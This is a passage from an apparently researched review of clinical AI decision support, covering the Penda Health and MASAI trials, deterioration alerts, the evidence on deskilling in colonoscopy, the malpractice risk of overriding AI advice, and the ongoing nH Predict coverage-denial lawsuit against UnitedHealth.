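Korom and colleagues earlier reported a more encouraging result from the same network. They examined 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, after Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

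These results are compatible with the trial's because the two studies measured different things.

| | Earlier study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Rate without the tool | About 57% of visits for treatment errors | 2.0% of patients |
| Effect of the tool | 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference |
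| Encouragement to use it | Coaching and feedback on individual performance | None beyond routine use |

The 57% was calculated from the study's published effect sizes. Many of these errors would have had no visible effect within two weeks, since the raters also marked clinicians down for omitting advice to the patient or a follow-up plan. When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded.

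The raters had only the notes, so they could assess recorded decisions but could not tell better care from better record-keeping. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but started writing down the answer only after a red alert would seem to have improved. When two raters assessed the same visit, they agreed only modestly more than chance would predict on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis. The improvement may still be real, and the trial's physicians also preferred the notes and treatment plans of officers with the tool.

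In the earlier study, Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, so it could count the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. Managers then told clinicians how they compared with their peers, and respected colleagues at each clinic coached them. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool during the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts, so the improvement can't be attributed to coaching alone.

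Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before it warned them. The share of their visits in which any field was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. The later trial began in the same network only four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Anything they remembered from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

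### Breast screening by protocol

At Penda, each officer decided how much to rely on the tool. In the Swedish breast screening trial MASAI, the researchers decided much of this in advance. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored every examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

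Sánchez summarises the results for 105,934 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44.2% lower. A screening programme can detect more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the researchers could conclude that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

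These results are compatible with the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers using the software caught fewer of the cancers it had missed. Taib's team deliberately included many such cancers, while ordinary screening finds only a few cancers of any kind per 1,000 women. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers overall, but they may still have missed some because the software gave no warning. The higher total is not proof that they checked low-scoring images as carefully as before.

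MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman) or deaths from breast cancer. For every 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that the next screening round would have found anyway, and some may never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many of the extra diagnoses helped.

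### Automatic calls for help

A hospital can also send alerts directly to a team that must respond, bypassing the ward staff. Epic's Deterioration Index uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age to estimate whether a hospital patient is getting dangerously worse, and updates the score every 15 minutes. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, the software notifies a rapid-response team of critical care specialists when a patient reaches the highest-risk category.

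A study published in July 2026 compared outcomes among 23,132 high-risk patients before and after the hospitals introduced this system, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Rapid-response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of hospital stays, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

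This is a large fall in deaths, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish how much of it the alerts caused. The odds of death fell by 24%, or 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. Differences missing from the records could explain more of the fall. If the extra calls alone had produced the adjusted fall, roughly one in every three or four would have had to save a life, which seems too many. Some patients may instead have benefited because help came sooner. The hospitals had also trained staff and raised awareness of deterioration, and the researchers credit the combination of these measures and the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm", not the algorithm itself.

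An earlier study of the same index was better designed to isolate the effect of an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used data on 9,938 patients at one academic hospital to compare those whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. Alerts, together with a set routine for nurses and doctors to follow, reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points. An escalation could be a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The two studies' results can't be combined as evidence for one effect, because this study counted fewer rapid-response calls as a success, while in New Jersey more of those calls were part of the treatment.

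When staff are free to ignore such alerts, their choices can make a tool look better than it is. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians reassessed or treated only 48.4% of 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of the patients they reassessed or treated and 2.07% of the rest. However, a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert might not have been reassessed in time, and the arrest would then have been counted under usual care. There were only about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second, so a few such cases would affect the comparison.

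The best evidence that early warnings can save lives comes from a randomised trial of a different system, which searches nurses' records for signs of concern. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial supports the general idea behind the New Jersey programme, but not the size of the effect reported there.

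### From better decisions to better health

Doctors in a vignette study get full credit for correcting a mistake, but in a clinic the correction improves a patient's health only if the original plan would have done harm and the patient follows the new one. At Penda, for example, the earlier study implies that the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within 14 days, the tool would prevent three to four failures per 1,000 patients. That would be a worthwhile benefit for software that cost about four cents per patient, but too small for the trial to detect.

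Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better with little treatment. A child with a viral cough will usually recover with or without an unnecessary antibiotic, but avoiding the prescription is still the better decision because it saves money and spares the child possible side effects. Other benefits appear too late for the trial's telephone call on day 14 to detect. For example, treating high blood pressure properly may prevent a stroke ten years later.

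A tool's effect on outcomes also depends on how ill the patients are. The best estimate from Kenya was 23% lower odds of treatment failure, or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. In New Jersey, an 18% reduction in the odds of death would mean about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000, because nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients had been dying. A tool that improves decisions by the same amount everywhere will therefore seem much more effective on a hospital ward than in a clinic where most patients will soon recover.

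## Does relying on decision support weaken unaided skill?

A decision-support tool can improve a doctor's work while she uses it and still leave her worse at working without it. Experienced clinicians may lose skills (deskilling), and trainees may never gain them (never-skilling). A clinician may also practise one part of a task less because the tool does it reliably, and get better at other parts (a shift of skills).

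Researchers could demonstrate deskilling by randomly assigning experienced clinicians to work with or without the tool, then testing everyone without it. The same trial in beginners could demonstrate never-skilling. To demonstrate a shift of skills, researchers would also have to measure performance on the tasks that were supposed to improve. The studies published so far fall short of these designs, and the most informative ones concern colonoscopy.

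### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes any she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel lining.

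*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. For a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done in the three months after it on days when the software was off. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

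Before installation, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the software, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 patients that they would have caught a few months earlier. They found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

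### What else could explain the fall

The second group of patients had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, which would lower the rate. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the analysis divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

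The study's timing also complicates the comparison. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer adenomas. But the count leaves out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than the count did. The change in patients is harder to rule out as a cause, because those from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

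Detection was also lower than before, at 25.3%, on days when the software was on, although randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about eight percentage points. One explanation is that the doctors had become less attentive and the software only partly made up for it. Another is that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software helped a little. Data from a centre that never installed the software could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study included no such centre.

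Much of the fall came from the five women doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why the software should affect women more, and a result that depends so heavily on five people may not hold elsewhere.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would harm patients just as much, but attention could recover much faster than a lost ability. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked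 for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Results from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided skill. A Japanese centre put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Over three years, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced the software kept improving when they worked without it. Those with lower rates showed no significant change.

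An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That is too strong for a study at one centre with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Doctors may also improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of unaided skill. The editorial notes that some of the researchers developed the software. It also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.

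Henry and East raised a different concern about the Japanese results, suggesting that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The figures for invasive cancers were 1.8% without the software and 0.7% with it, and those for high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, were 4.6% and 3.0%. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group gave the counts: 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas compared with 72. The percentages fit these counts if they are shares of all the growths found, but not if they are shares of patients, since 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%, not 4.6%. If they are shares of growths, the software would lower the share of serious ones just by finding more harmless ones.

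The difference in high-grade adenomas then nearly disappears, but there are still about twice as many cancers without the software. Okumura's group replied that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the patients had probably differed from the start. That is plausible but can't be confirmed from the counts. Neither letter settles whether the doctors' unaided skill changed.

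The newest test is from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth on the bowel lining).

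| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the software was removed than at the start. The less experienced doctors had found more with the software, but there was no sign in the adjusted results that they had learned to find more without it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the one in Poland.

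The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software before their final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software, which fits the idea that the Polish doctors had become less attentive. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced group took their final test an average of about 17 months after the first phase, long enough for ordinary practice to make up for a loss. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both studies, has said that more research is needed to confirm deskilling.

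### Who hands the work over

Whether a doctor loses skill probably depends on how much of the work she lets the software do. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about this. None relied on the software alone. Early-career doctors relied on it most and often responded to every alert, even for tiny growths that might not matter. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves and used the software to catch what they missed. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software, though several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

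Barkun and colleagues attribute these differences to three kinds of trust: whether doctors believe the software finds growths that matter, whether it fits into the examination without too many false alarms, and whether they expect later versions to be better. Some sceptics kept experimenting with software they didn't yet find useful because they expected it to improve. The study included few interviews and didn't measure anyone's detection rate, so it can't show that the doctors who delegated more became less skilled.

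They do suggest a limit to the Polish result. Those doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and the software came on whether or not they wanted it. In ordinary practice, many doctors at that stage might have turned it off. The doctors most willing to delegate may be those who have had the least time to build their own skills. In a survey reported in AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, one-quarter of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system worried about relying too much on the AI tool, although nearly 78% liked using it.

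### Trainees who learn to spot growths

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. Each trainee had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without the software, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns of the opposite, that relying on the software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the software is taken away.

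Those who had trained with the software also spent slightly longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught them to look more carefully, which would mean the software helped them build skill rather than making them dependent on it.

The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. In earlier research that the paper cites, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If the standard deviation between trainees is six percentage points, the difference between two groups of three would have a standard error of about five points even if the training made no difference. The observed gap of about five points could therefore be due to which doctors happened to be in each group. The result is encouraging, but a larger trial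 is needed to test it.

### Learning to reason about a diagnosis

Results from colonoscopy may not apply to diagnostic reasoning. Spotting a growth depends on steady attention to a moving image, and attention can slip within weeks. Experienced doctors reason partly from what Sánchez calls illness scripts, mental summaries that link a disease to its causes, mechanism and the way patients present. An expert would probably lose these slowly, while a trainee who seldom works through a case alone might never form them. This is a hypothesis, because no study in Sánchez's review tested doctors' unaided reasoning after months of LLM use.

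In a Guardian article summarised by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Stanford medical student Simar Bajaj and Johns Hopkins trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran describe how decision support could weaken unaided skill. A trainee asked to list possible diagnoses used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what she had missed, sometimes with embarrassment. She can now ask OpenEvidence and get a nearly perfect list at once. Bajaj and Sakran argue that the struggle is the purpose of the exercise. They add that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason might learn again, but one who never learned might not.

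Trainees could always look up such a list in a textbook, and a good list may introduce diagnoses they would not have considered. The effect probably depends on whether they attempt the case first. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do but less confident of keeping up with the facts, so AI helps her where she needs it. She says that her students and residents have not yet mastered what doctors do.

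Most experiments with students measure how well they perform while using the tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who could use ChatGPT-4o chose the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those with only traditional resources. The immediate benefit is large, but the result doesn't show how well the students would have diagnosed a similar case a month later without ChatGPT.

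A trial in software engineering had a better design. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had 52 engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed them all on what they had learned. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. The trial covered one short task and tested learning straight afterwards. Medical schools could run the same experiment with written cases and repeat the test months later.

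AI built for teaching may have a different effect from AI that supplies answers. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled nine trials of LLM learning aids with 609 participants. Clinical skills were about half a standard deviation better with the aids, but the confidence interval ran from no benefit to almost one standard deviation, and the reviewers rated the certainty very low. A single trial of an LLM that played a patient, leaving the student to ask the questions and work out the diagnosis, found a much larger benefit.

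The closest evidence on whether experienced professionals lose knowledge comes from accountants. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of a group who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, and accounting is unlike examining a patient, but the study covered a much longer period than any of the colonoscopy studies.

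Doctors who are still building experience already use these tools heavily. Recent graduates were the heaviest users in the JAMA study of OpenEvidence. In a survey of 3,151 American physicians reported in EMARKETER's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age*, older doctors were more hesitant to use AI. Heavy use is not evidence of lost skill, but it makes the question urgent because researchers will soon struggle to find a comparison group of trainees who have never used an LLM.

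### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Doctors don't need to keep every skill they once had. Tanner gives the example of Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States. When younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, he worried that they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and some patients still need open surgery, but a hospital can keep a few surgeons who know how to do it and call one in when needed.

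Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, apply a similar argument to AI. They suggest that endoscopists may be spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter, which they call "skill reallocation". They go too far in saying that the Polish study shows this already happening, since it measured none of those other skills. Detection with the software was also no better than before it was installed, so there was little sign of an overall gain.

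A rough calculation shows how often the software would have to run for patients to benefit overall despite a loss of unaided skill. Suppose the software caused the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. In trials, the software raised detection by about eight points. If that gain were added to the original rate, the doctors would reach 36.5% with the software, and patients overall would benefit if it ran in more than 43% of colonoscopies. If the gain were added to the lowered rate, the doctors would reach only 30.5%, and the software would have to run in more than 74%. At the 25.3% they actually reached, patients would be worse off even if it always ran. This calculation counts every adenoma equally, although the small ones that the software mostly adds are less likely to matter. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised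 trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the abilities that people need when the tool is "absent, degraded, or misleading". In the simplest case, a cyber-attack takes down a hospital's software and all the staff lose it at once, so nobody can call in a colleague who still has it. If most of them have also lost the skill, they may do worse than they did before the hospital bought the tool.

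Unusual patients are a problem even when the software is running. Pedersen and colleagues point out that precancerous changes can look different in people with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the images used to train the Norwegian software may not have included such cases. If the software misses such a change, a doctor used to waiting for a marker would have to find it herself, with little recent practice at searching unaided.

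The keyhole example also leaves out the need to check the tool. A surgeon doesn't have to open the abdomen to find out whether a keyhole operation went well, but a doctor who checks software for missed growths has to search for them, which is the task the software was meant to make easier. Likewise, a doctor checking an LLM's diagnosis needs to reason about the case to notice what the answer leaves out. If she loses that ability, she may still approve each answer without being able to catch the mistakes. A hospital might reasonably accept this for a tool that is more accurate than its doctors, but it should then test the tool as if nobody were checking it.

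## What do clinicians risk by overriding a recommendation?

A doctor who checks a tool's advice and finds it wrong may still hesitate to override it, for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. Suppose the doctor treating the 74-year-old woman with high blood pressure rejects the software's recommendation to add a third drug. If the patient then has a stroke, the patient's lawyer will find the rejected recommendation in the record. If the doctor adds the drug and the patient falls, the doctor can cite the recommendation in her defense.

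Lawsuits are fairly rare but affect how doctors practise. Jena and colleagues (2011), in *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty*, found that about 7.4% of American physicians faced a claim each year and 1.6% had one that led to a payment. Insurance usually covers the financial cost, but not the worry or the time. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American military hospitals, where serving personnel could not sue for malpractice. Doctors' immunity from these lawsuits reduced the intensity of those patients' hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. The study did not involve decision support, but it suggests that fear of a lawsuit can lead doctors to provide care they would otherwise consider unnecessary.

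### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the required standard and that this caused an injury. American courts usually ask what a reasonable doctor in the same specialty would have done. English courts use the Bolam test. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that under this test, the court considers whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. A judge can reject the professionals' view if it is illogical. The Bolam test still applies when clinicians use AI, according to a legal statement published in July and reported in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

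These tests compare the doctor with other doctors, so neither following nor rejecting the software's advice is negligent in itself. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this reasoning to American physicians in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. The legal result depends on whether the advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

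| Advice and response | Advice matches standard care | Advice departs from standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | No injury | No injury |
| Right, rejected | Injury, probably liable | Injury, probably not liable |
| Wrong, followed | Injury, probably not liable | Injury, probably liable |
| Wrong, rejected | No injury | No injury |

In both cases of probable liability, the doctor departed from standard care and left the patient worse off. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to follow standard advice they are unsure about, even if it may be wrong for the patient, and to avoid unusual advice that may be right. According to MedTech Dive, the three lawyers worry that doctors will use AI only to confirm decisions they have already made, and so lose the benefit of a tool that outperforms them.

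If following wrong advice and overriding correct advice would harm the patient equally, a doctor should override once she is more than 50% sure that the advice is wrong. Now suppose she expects no lawsuit after following standard advice, but fears one after a mistaken override and considers it twice as bad as the harm to the patient. Counting both the harm and the lawsuit, she sees a mistaken override as three times as bad as mistakenly following the advice, so she will override only if she is at least 75% sure. If she is between 50% and 75% sure, she will follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

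But standard care is often more flexible than the software's recommendation. Few reasonable doctors would add a third blood pressure drug after learning that the patient had stopped one of the first two because of dizziness. If the doctor leaves it out and records what the patient told her, she has probably met the standard, whatever happens next. Her legal risk is greater when she overrides advice because of an impression she can't explain, and she is also more likely to be mistaken in those cases.

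### What mock jurors decide

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Two earlier experiments, in which members of the public judged invented cases, help explain why.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge whether a physician's treatment decision was reasonable. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which the patient came to harm. An AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But when it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving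 standard care did not protect physicians in the same way.

The second result differs from the legal analysis, in which standard care is the safe choice. Participants seem to have given physicians credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. When the AI recommended unusual care, a physician could get credit for only one. According to HealthExec, Price and his co-authors expected courts to accept AI advice as an excuse for unusual care well before they held doctors liable for rejecting it. The mock jurors were already somewhat inclined both to excuse doctors who followed the AI and to blame those who rejected it.

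In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults about a radiologist whose patient had sued over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers kept the scan and the injury the same but varied what they told participants about the AI. These are the shares who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

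| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |

Participants were clearly more likely to blame the radiologist if she had dismissed an AI flag. They were only slightly less likely, if at all, to blame her when an AI system had made the same mistake than when there was no AI. A radiologist who thinks about lawsuits therefore has more to lose from disagreeing with the software than she can gain from agreeing with it.

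Jurors can reasonably take a correct flag into account, because it suggests that a careful reader could have seen the abnormality. But a trial presents only the case that went wrong. Suppose the software examines 1,000 scans, correctly flags nine bleeds and wrongly flags 50 healthy scans. A radiologist who dismisses all 50 false alarms and one real bleed is right in 50 of her 51 dismissals. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants blamed the radiologist less often when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A defence lawyer could present such figures if the hospital had measured them.

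Neither experiment reproduced a trial. Participants read short summaries, heard no competing experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors. Most real claims end before a jury decides them, and in England judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. The experiments are better evidence of whether jurors would react more or less favourably to a doctor than of how likely the doctor is to lose.

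### Why so few judgments give guidance

Courts have decided few cases about injuries involving medical AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, searched about 800 American cases and found 51 that concerned physical injuries linked to software, most of it conventional. In an older study of guidelines, *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation*, Hyams and colleagues (1995) examined 259 malpractice claims and found that guidelines had played a part in 17. Lawyers used them against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's defence in four. Seventeen cases are too few to estimate the risk of departing from a guideline, but they are consistent with the fear that written advice helps the patient's lawyer more than the doctor's.

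British defence organisations, which support doctors facing claims, mostly warn about following a faulty recommendation rather than overriding a sound one. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports their advice that doctors remain liable even if the technology malfunctions. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports that one of them, the Medical Protection Society, argues that clinicians could bear all the liability for a defective system because product liability law does not clearly treat AI as a product. Clyde & Co says that NHS trusts cannot escape their own duty to patients by delegating work to AI. A patient may therefore have a claim against the hospital as well as the doctor.

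Doctors in the United States have asked for legal protection from AI's mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). If this protection covered doctors who followed a faulty recommendation but not those who rejected a sound one, it would strengthen the incentive to defer to the AI.

The standard of care may also change. If AI becomes part of ordinary care, a court could decide that a reasonable doctor would have consulted it, or even followed it. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have no duty to rely on a tool unless their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge whether it suits the patient. This rule would protect a doctor who rejected advice from an untested product, but it would offer less protection to one who overrode a well-tested tool that outperforms doctors.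 The case for requiring a good reason to override is also strongest for such tools.

### nH Predict and care after hospital

A doctor can override her software's recommendation, but an insurer can still refuse to pay for the treatment she chooses. A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, concerns such refusals. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

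*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit. Lokken fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, but both sides' positions are in the court documents.

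According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians, whatever the treating doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow it. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. News reports have called this a "90% error rate", but the figure covers only the denials that patients appealed. Potter says that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about two reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 998. The error rate among those could be much lower, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It could also be high, since very ill patients may be unable to appeal.

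UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. Only physicians employed as medical directors can deny care, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. Even on this account, the prediction can influence when a reviewer first considers ending payment.

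The court has not decided which account is true. In February 2025 it had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were correct to decide whether the case could continue. It dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The other two concern whether UnitedHealth broke its own insurance contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

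In March 2026, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed the tool to supplant physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is grounds for suspicion, but naviHealth's arrival also changed who reviewed the requests, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

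The case was still far from a verdict in late 2026. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had set 31 December as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected customers, and December 2027 as the earliest likely trial date. In September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and told both sides to propose later dates (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to argue that the plaintiffs could not reclaim part of premiums that were based on rates filed with regulators. The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid because they did not receive the promised review process (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

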